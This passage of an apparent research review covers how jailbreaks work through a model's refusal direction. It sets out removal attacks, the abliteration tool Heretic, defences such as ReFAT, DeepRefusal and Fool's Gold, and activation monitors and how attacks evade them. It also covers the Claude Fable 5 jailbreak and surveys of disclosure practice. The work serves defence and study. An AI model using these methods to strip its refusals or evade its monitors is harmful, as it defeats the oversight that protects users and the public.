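Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replaced the search with the refusal direction. They first tested whether jailbreaks act through it. They took 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of hand-written templates on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Successful jailbreaks of all four kinds had shifted the activations away from the refusal direction by much more than chance would explain. Yu and colleagues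 then ran these jailbreaks again while resetting each prompt's position along the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + m r̂

Here m is the average projection of the same requests without a jailbreak. In the earlier two-number example, harmful requests average 3 along the refusal direction, so a jailbroken request at (1.2, 4) would become (3, 4).

Yu and colleagues report that resetting the refusal signal to the level it has for harmful requests "effectively disables all attacks" without harming the quality of the output. This is limited evidence that the attacks work by changing the signal. Arditi and colleagues had found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so the reset could bring refusals back even if a jailbreak had worked another way. The test does show that the later layers still respond to the signal under all four attacks.

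A second test compared the refusal direction with 99 random disturbances of the same length on each request. Directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging, and Yu and colleagues conclude that removing the direction approximates the worst case. But a random vector in thousands of dimensions barely changes any particular signal, so doing more damage than 99 of them is weak evidence. Comparing the direction with disturbances found by gradient search would have been more convincing.

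Their method, ReFAT, trains on three terms:

loss = −p × E[log P(refusal | x, H(x) − R)] − (1 − p) × E[log P(refusal | x, H(x))] − E[log P(helpful answer | x′, H(x′))]

E denotes an average, x a harmful request, x′ a harmless one, and R the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at each layer. With probability p, training subtracts R from the activations of a harmful request, which on average moves them to where those of harmless requests lie, and the model must still refuse. The third term keeps the model helpful. Yu and colleagues recompute R every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the activations change along with the weights. The method takes 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning and no extra backward passes, while latent adversarial training needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes per step.

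The table gives attack success rates averaged over three automated judges. Continuous adversarial training, the best comparison, perturbs the prompt's embeddings and does not use any findings about refusal.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Removing the refusal direction | Harmless but risky-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
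| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
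| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% | 87.9% |
| ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

ReFAT and continuous adversarial training score within about three points of each other against GCG on every model. ReFAT does better against PAIR, by 5 to 24 points, and much better against removal of the refusal direction, the attack it trains on. The finding about refusal therefore reduced the computation needed for training and added protection against some attacks, but a developer could have got much of the benefit without it.

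Performance in ordinary use suffered little. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.7 points. The last column may be too favourable, because its 100 test requests came from XSTest, the benchmark that also supplied 150 training examples.

GCG and PAIR searched against the trained models directly, but Yu and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for ReFAT. Several of the GCG prompts that still worked made the model reply in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suspect the instructions they used to compute the direction were too uniform, and suggest a more varied set. This fits the finding by Ifebi and colleagues that harm signals are weak in languages with little training data.

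### Removing the direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, took the idea further with a method called DeepRefusal:

1. Before training, they compute one refusal direction r̂ and check that adding it causes refusals and removing it prevents them. They keep this direction fixed.
2. During training, they draw a random 0 or 1 for each layer l (Q) and for each token position t in that layer (M). Each is 1 with probability p.
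3. Where both are 1, they remove the direction from the activations h:

   h′ = h − Q × M × (r̂ · h) r̂

4. For some harmful requests, they also start the reply with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and train the model to refuse from there. This step comes from Qi and colleagues.

At the chosen setting of p = 0.5, each position loses the refusal direction in about a quarter of the layers, so the model has to learn to refuse from whatever signal remains. Some models may already have backup signals for refusal, since Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found features that contribute to refusal only after researchers suppress others.

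Xie and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with p = 0, which leaves only the harmful openings. It complied with 50% of GCG prompts, 46.7% of requests disguised as programming tasks, and 77.7% of requests after the direction was removed. At p = 0.5, these figures fell to 2%, 0% and 3.3%. Removing the direction in training therefore also helped against attacks that do not target it directly, which makes this the clearest case of a defence benefiting from the finding. The protection appeared suddenly, as removing the direction still worked on 73.5% of requests at p = 0.3.

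The defence also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sound harmful. At p = 0.5, it refused 28.5% of 200 such requests, compared with 20% at p = 0 and 49.5% at p = 1. Its general knowledge hardly changed, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Three other models lost between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Ordinary refusal training also lowered MT-Bench scores, by less than the defence did on the two Llama models and by more on Mistral and Gemma.

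Xie and colleagues compared DeepRefusal with circuit breakers, a 2024 defence that blocks harmful output using representation rerouting, the method Che and colleagues tested for unlearning. Xie and colleagues attacked each defence by removing the refusal direction, both with the direction from the original model and with one recomputed on the defended model, as an attacker who knew about the defence would do.

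| Model | Source of the direction | Original model | Circuit breakers | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original model | 90.4% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| | Defended model | | 66.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original model | 92.5% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| | Defended model | | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Original model | 78.9% | 27.8% | 1.3% |
| | Defended model | | 39.5% | 0.0% |

Recomputing the refusal direction raised the attack's success rate from 7.9% to 66% against circuit breakers on Llama 2, and from 0% to 36.9% against DeepRefusal. On Llama 3, the old direction worked better against circuit breakers. An attacker with the original model can try both directions and keep the better one, which puts the success rate against circuit breakers between 39.5% and 66%. Against the better of the two attacks, DeepRefusal protects two models well and the third poorly. Latent adversarial training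 gave almost no protection on Llama 3, where the two attacks succeeded on 87.5% and 91% of requests.

Circuit breakers did better against text attacks. They blocked all GCG attempts on three of the four models, but on Llama 3 the requests disguised as programming tasks still succeeded 45.7% of the time. Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers cut Llama 3's score in school mathematics from 75.4% to 42.8%. The lower figure is doubtful because the general-knowledge and mathematics scores they list for Llama 3 with circuit breakers are identical to those for Mistral, which looks like a copying error.

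One of their results casts doubt on ReFAT. They built a version of DeepRefusal that recomputes the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, and removing the direction from the resulting model succeeded on 75.8% of requests. They found that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed the tests for adding and removing refusal. Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for ReFAT on the same base model, but the variant was not ReFAT itself, and the two studies used slightly different attacks and judges. Settling the question would require testing both defences against the same attack, using a recomputed direction.

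### Varying how a model refuses

Why does refusal concentrate in one direction at all? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this partly to the repetitive wording of training examples. For the first token of a refusal, the gradient at the last layer is

g = Wp − w_r

where w_r is the output vector for that token, W contains the vectors for all tokens, and p holds the model's predicted probabilities. If every example begins with the same token, every training step pushes the activations towards the same w_r. Labunets measures the concentration with the stable rank:

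stable rank = (the sum of the squared singular values) / (the largest squared singular value)

The singular values measure how far a set of vectors extends in each of several perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and k if they are spread equally over k perpendicular directions. The stable rank of the first tokens in a set of refusals is 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that begin with the most common one. If 60 of 80 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/60 ≈ 1.3. If the refusals are split equally among 16 first tokens, it is 16.

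To test whether varied openings make refusal more robust, Labunets trained versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Each run stopped at the first checkpoint where the model refused at least 60% of the questions, so that every version started from a similar refusal rate. With more varied openings, the refusal activations spread over more directions, and removing a single direction restored fewer answers.

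Varied refusal wording takes almost no effort to add to a training set, but without this explanation developers had little reason to expect it to matter. Llama 2 opened nearly all its refusals with one of two stock phrases, so there is room for more variety. But Labunets did not cover attacks on several directions, and Piras and colleagues had already shown that removing several directions can work where removing one fails, so an informed attacker would start with that method. Labunets also doubts that varied wording is a complete defence by itself. The experiments measured refusal and harmfulness, so they provide little evidence about the effect on general ability.

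Another defence misleads the attacker's measurement of the refusal direction. Russinovich, reviewing earlier defences, describes decoy direction optimisation, from an anonymous 2026 submission. It adds a strong signal to the activations of harmful requests, at right angles to the refusal direction, so that an attacker who uses a difference of means finds and removes the decoy instead. Attack success rose back to 65% when the attacker re-estimated the direction with the defence in mind.

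Simple algebra limits what any decoy can do. Let μ and ν be the harmful and harmless means, with the decoy included, and let r̂ be the direction of μ − ν. Removing r̂ changes the difference between the means to

(μ − ν) − (r̂ · (μ − ν)) r̂ = 0

The average difference therefore disappears at the layer and position where the attacker measures, including both the refusal and decoy parts. The decoy can protect refusal only through signals at other layers or positions, or through differences that do not appear in the averages. An attacker who measures in more places has a better chance of finding them.

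### Training false answers to appear once refusal is gone

Russinovich's own defence, Fool's Gold, accepts that attackers will remove refusal from released weights and makes the answers they get unreliable. He trains the model to produce decoys, fluent answers with one essential detail wrong, but only after someone has removed the refusal direction. The training loss is:

loss = −log P_attacked(decoy | harmful request) − log P_released(refusal | harmful request) + 2 × KL(released model, original model)

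P_attacked comes from a copy of the model with the refusal direction removed. The training code re-estimates this direction every 100 steps. The KL term keeps the released model's replies to harmless requests similar to the original model's. In later rounds, Russinovich attacks the current version, samples 16 answers to each request, and trains the model to favour the flawed ones over the usable ones.

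He first used a harmless marker phrase to test whether training can tie a behaviour to the attacked state. When he trained the model under the simulated attack, 0.55% of its replies began with the marker before a real attack and 99.98% did afterwards. With ordinary training, the figures were 78.31% and 0.14%. This supports the finding by Zhao and colleagues that refusal is separate from other information in the model, since removing refusal leaves a state that developers can train.

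In the main experiment, Russinovich removed refusal from eight defended models using directions he re-estimated on each one. In seven of them, 51% to 90% of answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the same models without the defence. An AI judge rated the answers, and correcting its ratings with a human expert's verdicts reduced the estimated gains by about half.

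Attackers who know about the defence can recover some of the lost content. One attack combined the details that recurred most often across 64 answers. It reconstructed a usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests on the defended Qwen3-14B, compared with 18 on the undefended model. On Qwen3.5-27B it succeeded for 62.5% of requests. Fine-tuning the defended Qwen3-14B on another model's unchecked answers reduced its share of flawed answers from 83% to 30%. After the same fine-tuning, the undefended model gave correct details about as often as the defended one, so little of the defence's effect remained.

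Across seven models, the defence lowered the share of correct answers to ordinary laboratory questions by about one percentage point before any attack. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, also gave specific wrong answers about five percentage points more often. Falsified instructions could themselves be dangerous. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9% of the defended outputs were judged potentially more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed ones. The defence also requires that the original model never becomes public, because attackers would use that model instead.

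### Detecting harm before the suffix begins

A suffix cannot change the activations of a request that comes before it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, built a detector, SALO, on this fact. They first took pairs of prompts that differed in one harmful word and copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, three consecutive layers at a time. Across 40 pairs, copying caused refusals most often at the harmful word and, in the middle layers, at the tokens just after it. The effect weakened at later tokens, then partly recovered at the last one, where most refusal research measures the signal.

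SALO reads the activations M from a window of layers at all token positions. It slides small filters over them, each three layers high and two, three or five tokens wide, and keeps the strongest response of each filter anywhere in the prompt. Leaving out a normalisation step,

v_w = the maximum over layers and positions of ReLU(K_w ∗ M), for w = 2, 3, 5

score = sigmoid(a · [v₂, v₃, v₅] + b)

where K_w is the set of filters of width w, ∗ slides them across the activations, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a and b are learned. Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts, with known jailbreaks removed. They set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and compared it with a linear probe and with a filter that flags improbable text without reading activations. The table gives the share of attack prompts that the model refused or the detector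 flagged.

| Model and attack | Refused by the model alone | Improbable-text filter | Linear probe | SALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GCG | 71.2% | 100% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AutoDAN | 55.6% | 32.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 44.6% | 100% | 71.0% | 96.5% |
| Mistral 7B, AutoDAN | 3.2% | 0% | 32.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GCG | 88.3% | 100% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 54.4% | 67.2% | 98.8% | 100% |

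The text filter caught every GCG prompt, so GCG alone does not justify SALO. SALO's advantage is that it covers both attacks, and it beat the probe on AutoDAN by a wide margin only on Mistral. These rates count all attack prompts, including those the model would have refused anyway, so they do not measure how many successful jailbreaks SALO would have stopped.

Checking every position for the strongest response mattered most for detection. When Hu and colleagues averaged over positions instead, detection of AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100% to 0%. Replacing the wider filters with ones that read one layer and one token at a time reduced GCG detection by only about five percentage points.

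They then gave GCG access to SALO and had it search for suffixes that lower the detector's score. SALO still flagged 84.3% of the prompts, close to its rates on ordinary GCG, and the attack succeeded on only 7%. But this search prioritised evading SALO over getting a harmful answer, and many of the suffixes that evaded it turned the request into nonsense. A search that balanced the two goals might do better.

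A suffix may be able to evade the detector because extra tokens can raise a filter's strongest response, and some of the learned weights in *a* may be negative, so a higher response can lower the score. Rewording the request also weakens the protection, because it changes the activations at the request's own tokens.

Tests of other monitors were less encouraging. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) attacked several kinds of activation monitor, trying to evade detection and still jailbreak the model. Against harmfulness probes, their attacks could often reduce the share of harmful cases detected from 100% to 0% while keeping a 90% jailbreak success rate. On a harder task, writing database queries, evading the monitor made the model perform worse. The contrast with Hu and colleagues' result suggests that the outcome depends heavily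 on how the attack is designed, and that passing a defender's own adaptive test is weak evidence that a monitor is secure.

SALO also depends on the model understanding the request, so Hu and colleagues warn that it may miss encoded text that the model fails to decode. They have not tested it on models with 70 billion parameters or more. At its threshold, SALO flags one in ten of XSTest's harmless but risky-sounding prompts. Hu and colleagues expect far fewer false alarms on ordinary requests but give no measured rate.

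### Different defences for hosted models and released weights

Hosted models need protection from text attacks. Training with the refusal direction, as DeepRefusal does, helped on some models but did not reliably beat methods that don't use it. On Llama 3, requests disguised as programming tasks succeeded 0.2% of the time against DeepRefusal, compared with 49.2% against latent adversarial training and 45.7% against circuit breakers. On Mistral, they succeeded 73.5% of the time against DeepRefusal and 15.4% against circuit breakers.

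ReFAT's low compute requirement matters less to a large company, which has the resources for a gradient search. The company's main advantage is that it can combine methods, training a model to refuse more robustly while also running a private activation monitor, such as SALO or the detector built by Yin and colleagues. The white-box tests by Hu and colleagues and by Bailey and colleagues assume a stronger attacker than most hosted services face, although an insider or someone who stole the weights would have the access those tests assume.

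Fool's Gold does not protect hosted models. When Russinovich jailbroke the defended Qwen3-14B with prompts, the model refused only 1.7% of the time, and 18.6% of its answers were flawed, about the same as for the original model.

Once a model's weights are released, downloaders can leave out a monitor or the step that suppresses attention hijacking, so only changes built into the weights can still protect the model. DeepRefusal makes such changes, and the most convenient attack is much less effective against it on some models. But Xie and colleagues did not test it against fine-tuning, which Hossain and colleagues found reliably removes refusal from open models. TAR, a defence against fine-tuning, held up well in tests by Che and colleagues, but Russinovich reports that later attacks, which need no gradients and preserve the model's abilities, broke both TAR and a similar defence called SEAM.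 He also cites ART, which trains against a simulated removal of the refusal direction. In its own evaluation, ART still had an escape rate of 49% to 68% against variants of that attack.

Blocking the easiest method may still be worthwhile. Nanda concluded that convenience explained much of the demand for models without refusals, so a defence like DeepRefusal could reduce the number of people who make their own. It would do less to reduce the number who use one, because a single person can fine-tune the defended model and share the result. Fool's Gold could still affect a shared copy if its maker had only removed the refusal direction. But many people download such copies for harmless reasons, and they could receive confident false answers without knowing the model had ever had a defence.

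## Reports from deployed and publicly shared models

There is plenty of evidence about open-weight models outside the laboratory, because people who erase a refusal direction from a model tend to put the method in the model's name. There is less evidence about hosted models. It comes from a few disclosed jailbreaks, and most public information about those comes from the companies concerned or the people who found them.

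### How many shared models have lost their refusals

Nanda counted about 5,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face in his review under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, including three with more than 100,000 downloads each. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, reports over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

Many of the 6,000 listings are probably copies. People who run models on a laptop usually want a compressed version, which stores the weights at lower precision, and volunteers make and upload these. For January 2024 to early March 2026, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) lists 3,471 original models whose makers deliberately removed safety training by any method, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. If abliterated models are copied at the same rate, the 6,000 listings would come from about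 1,800 distinct models. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the search results and did not check its labels against human judgement, so these totals are also approximate.

Two earlier surveys used broader definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted any model without adequate safeguards, including base models never trained to refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for keywords including "roleplay" as well as "abliterated".

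| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without adequate safeguards, with copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories that match safety-removal keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Originals with safety training removed by any method | 3,471 |
| WYSU | Models listed as abliterated, probably with copies | Over 6,000 |

### A tool that automates the method

Lin and colleagues also recorded how developers had made the models. Excluding compressed copies, they traced 1,620 to training or fine-tuning, 744 to merging several models into one, and 548 to abliteration, or about 19% of the models they could classify.

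The share has since risen sharply. In late 2025, the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. 10a Labs found no Heretic models from October 2025 and 132 from November. In the first quarter of 2026, Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals. Monthly releases of originals rose from about 89 before Heretic to about 338 afterwards.

Heretic probably did not cause the whole increase. If its 54% share held throughout, other methods produced about 155 models a month, above the earlier average of 89. Output may also have been climbing already during the 22 months that average covers. But the number of accounts producing such models grew from about 640 to 1,055, and Heretic's users were less likely to stop after one model than people who fine-tuned.

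The timing supports the distinction Shevlane and Dafoe drew between publishing an insight and publishing code. Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction in April 2024. For the next year and a half, according to 10a Labs, using it required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Most of the growth came after a program removed that requirement.

Abliteration does not seem to produce a more compliant model than fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues found that abliterated models answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 12.5% for the models they came from. Models made by training or fine-tuning answered 78%, compared with 21% for their original models. Each method added between 55 and 57 points. The two groups started from different models, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that understanding refusal mostly made it more convenient to remove.

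### What people do with these models

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 such applications by hand. The reviewers judged 14 of them (6%) to be built for malicious services. The two teams used different definitions and methods, so the difference between these percentages does not show that misuse has grown.

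The number of new applications began to climb steeply in mid-2025, a few months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to download and run models, which 43% of the applications mention. Models from a single family, Dolphin, power 30% of the applications. Developers apparently needed only a few uncensored models that were easy to install, and the hundreds that Heretic later added made less difference. This fits Nanda's view that one determined person can supply everyone else.

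Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and that someone who starts a new cloud machine may download the same model again. Developers also cannot see what people ask a model on their own computers, so evidence of harm is anecdotal. WYSU describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted help with scam calls and another recommended Heretic. It also describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, though it is unclear from the claim which model this was or how its maker had modified it. People also use these models for legitimate work, such as cybersecurity research.

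Some companies now sell access to such models. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 on a start-up called Abliteration, which offers a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. Gizmodo describes the start-up's models as trained to comply, so despite the company's name, they may make little use of the refusal direction. The link to the refusal direction is clearer for a service that 10a Labs profiled, because it sells access to a model modified with Heretic.

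### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

As far as public accounts show, the best-documented jailbreak of a hosted model in 2026 did not involve an explanation of how the model refuses requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their report alarmed the Trump administration, according to CyberScoop.

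Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Early that evening, the government sent a directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

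Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, disputed the severity of the finding. It said the bypass "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company argued that if regulators applied the same standard to everyone, withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

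In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. The first statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic reported that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

That comparison is good evidence that the Amazon report itself gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. Finding simple flaws in one codebase with weaker models does not show what Fable 5 would have found with the same prompt in a harder one. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but it also had a commercial interest in a low rating. A spokesperson told Axios that Amazon does not share details of its discussions with the government, so Amazon would not have settled the question publicly.

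The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Mythos 5 returned only for a group of approved US organisations. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company gave no figure for variations on the technique. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

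The fix introduced a classifier that flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained before the suspension that the model was too restrictive. Anthropic also began working with other companies on a shared scale for jailbreak severity and opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks.

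### Universal jailbreaks from public techniques

People have found universal jailbreaks as well as narrow bypasses in recent hosted models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The attacks combined simple techniques that were already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model.

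Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release, so the claim comes from people with relevant experience. It is still hard to evaluate because their article argues for better ways of reporting jailbreaks and does not name the four models or give success rates. The two models without a reported universal jailbreak may have had stronger safeguards, or the researchers may have spent less time on them.

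The claim agrees with Fang and colleagues' laboratory tests of uninformed attacks on GPT-5.1. If combinations of known prompts can defeat a frontier model's safeguards across many requests, attackers have little reason to study how it refuses. The two authors also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which suggests that prompt techniques are easy enough to teach.

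### Safeguards outside the model

Anthropic calls its approach to Fable 5 "defence in depth", meaning that it combines several safeguards because each will sometimes fail. Trained refusal and classifiers are only two of the safeguards a company can use.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What an explanation of refusal gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | In the model's weights | A target for the search |
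| Classifiers | In separate, smaller models that check requests and replies | Little, unless they read the main model's activations |
| Account monitoring | In stored conversations, which Anthropic keeps for 30 days for Fable 5 | Nothing |
| Limits on who may use the model | Before the first request | Nothing |

A simple calculation illustrates how much the outer safeguards limit the gain. Suppose an attack gets the model to comply with 40% of harmful requests and the classifiers miss 5% of those cases. If the two failures are independent, the attack succeeds on

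0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of requests

If an explanation of refusal raises the rate at which attacks get past the model's refusal to 90%, the attack succeeds on 4.5% of attempts. Even a perfect method for defeating refusal could not exceed 5%, because the classifiers would still stop the other 95%. Repeated attempts would raise the overall chance of success, but they would risk a suspended account.

The model and the classifiers may not fail independently in practice. A request that looks innocent can mislead both, which would make the true figure higher. An unreadable suffix might lower it, since the text filter in Hu and colleagues' tests caught every GCG prompt.

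The Amazon technique got past both the model's training and the classifiers. Fixing faulty code is ordinary work, so the request may never have triggered the model's internal signals for harm and refusal, in which case an attacker had nothing to suppress. The fix Anthropic described was a change to the classifiers. Separately, a security researcher claimed within days of the launch to have broken Fable 5's safety controls by prompting. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass the classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. A prompt can defeat one safeguard and leave the others working, so people can disagree about whether the same demonstration is a jailbreak.

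### Whether interpretability has broken a deployed model

None of these reports attributes a real-world jailbreak of a hosted model to interpretability. The closest cases are the transfer experiments on hosted GPT models, which show that such an attack is possible but not that anyone outside research has needed it.

The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that attackers don't use interpretability. Criminals have no reason to explain their methods, and researchers in some companies' reporting programmes sign agreements not to disclose theirs. The company usually sees only the prompt, which looks the same whether someone wrote it by intuition or chose it with a probe on an open model.

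With invented numbers, suppose 20 jailbreaks become public and one report in ten explains how the finder arrived at the prompt. If interpretability contributed to 5% of the jailbreaks, the chance that no report mentions it is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 90%

If it contributed to half of them, the chance is still about 36%. Finding no reports would therefore favour the lower rate over the higher one by a factor of only 2.5.

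## Surveys and statements on how researchers publish

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an attacker used interpretability research, but they can check what researchers release and how they justify releasing it. Three surveys have counted the ways security papers deal with the risk of misuse. Researchers explain their decisions in the ethics statements of individual papers, and the quality of their reasons varies.

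### Eighty papers on the security of language models

For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) read 80 peer-reviewed papers about attacks on language models and defences against them. They found the papers by keyword in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language processing research. Sixty date from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024. The team checked each paper for a discussion of ethics, a mention of misuse, usable code, and coordinated disclosure, which means telling a product's vendor about a flaw before publishing it.

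| What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 41 of 80 papers (51%) |
| Mention that others could misuse the work | 37% |
| Statement that the researchers told a vendor | None |
| No usable code (no link, a broken link or an empty repository) | 36% |

The count of zero reported disclosures is partly a result of which models the papers attacked. Many used BERT and RoBERTa, which Google and Meta released years ago, and some used small models that the researchers had trained themselves. Papers that attacked OpenAI's models did not mention disclosure either. The survey could only record what papers state, so a team that wrote to a company but left this out of its paper would count as not having disclosed.

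Disclosure is more common in computer security. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that 257 (22%) mention disclosing vulnerabilities. Many of the others presumably found no flaw in anyone's product, so the rate among papers that did find one must be higher. Even at 22%, a set of 80 papers would almost certainly include some that mention disclosure.

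Lent and colleagues' survey covers only part of the jailbreak research. Their search terms included "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion" but not "jailbreak", and they excluded preprints, such as the paper that introduced GCG. They fear that practice is worse outside peer review.

They also found that researchers disagree about whether their work could do harm. Several papers that propose defences say nobody could misuse them, while another warns that attackers could study its defence to get around it. The warning fits the evidence on activation monitors better, since Bailey and colleagues defeated several monitors by searching directly for ways around them.

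### Fifty-four papers on AI agents that hack

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined whether researchers who build AI agents for breaking into computer systems act on the dangers they recognise. They selected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that report building and testing such an agent. Their scoring scheme drew on the 2026 rules of security conferences and on the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research from the US Department of Homeland Security. Happe coded the papers, two language models coded them again as a check, and Happe and Cito reviewed the disagreements.

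Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) acknowledge that others could misuse the agent, and 8 (15%) report a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted disclosing a vulnerability or a bypass, restricting access to the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. In four of the eight papers, the only concrete step was to withhold the code or restrict access to it. Counting generic advice, such as hardening a system, raises the share to 33%. By comparison, 91% of the papers describe measures to keep the agent from doing damage during the experiment, such as running it in an isolated environment.

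The ratio of nearly four to one depends on these definitions. Happe and Cito also give the most charitable count they could, which treats protecting the laboratory as evidence of awareness of misuse and any unexplained decision not to release code as a precaution. On that count the gap is much smaller, with 96% of the papers recognising the danger and 70% acting on it.

Researchers who mention misuse are no more cautious about releasing their work. Among the 27 papers that published code or offensive prompts, 70% recognise the potential for misuse, compared with 44% of the rest, perhaps because releasing a tool prompts its makers to write about the risk. Preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as papers indexed in Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed work, though with 35 papers in one group and 19 in the other, the difference could be due to chance. These results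 don't support Lent and colleagues' fear about preprints.

In nine of the 54 papers, researchers bypassed a model's guardrails to make the agent work, and none of them reported the bypass to the model's provider. In three more, they chose a model because its safeguards were weaker. Researchers on three papers did contact a provider, but to report dangerous capabilities they had observed.

This result bears only loosely on jailbreak papers. For someone building a hacking agent, getting past refusal is a preliminary step, often with a known trick, and Happe and Cito think that researchers regard it as a by-product not worth reporting. In a jailbreak paper the bypass is the main result, so its authors are more likely to ask who should know. Nine papers are also very few. If 28% of all such researchers reported their bypasses, a group of nine would still include none about 5% of the time:

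(1 − 0.28)⁹ ≈ 0.05

The finding about misuse probably carries over better, because in any field it is easier to name a risk than to reduce it. Happe and Cito also looked only at what papers report, and they describe a missing item as a gap in reporting, without accusing the researchers.

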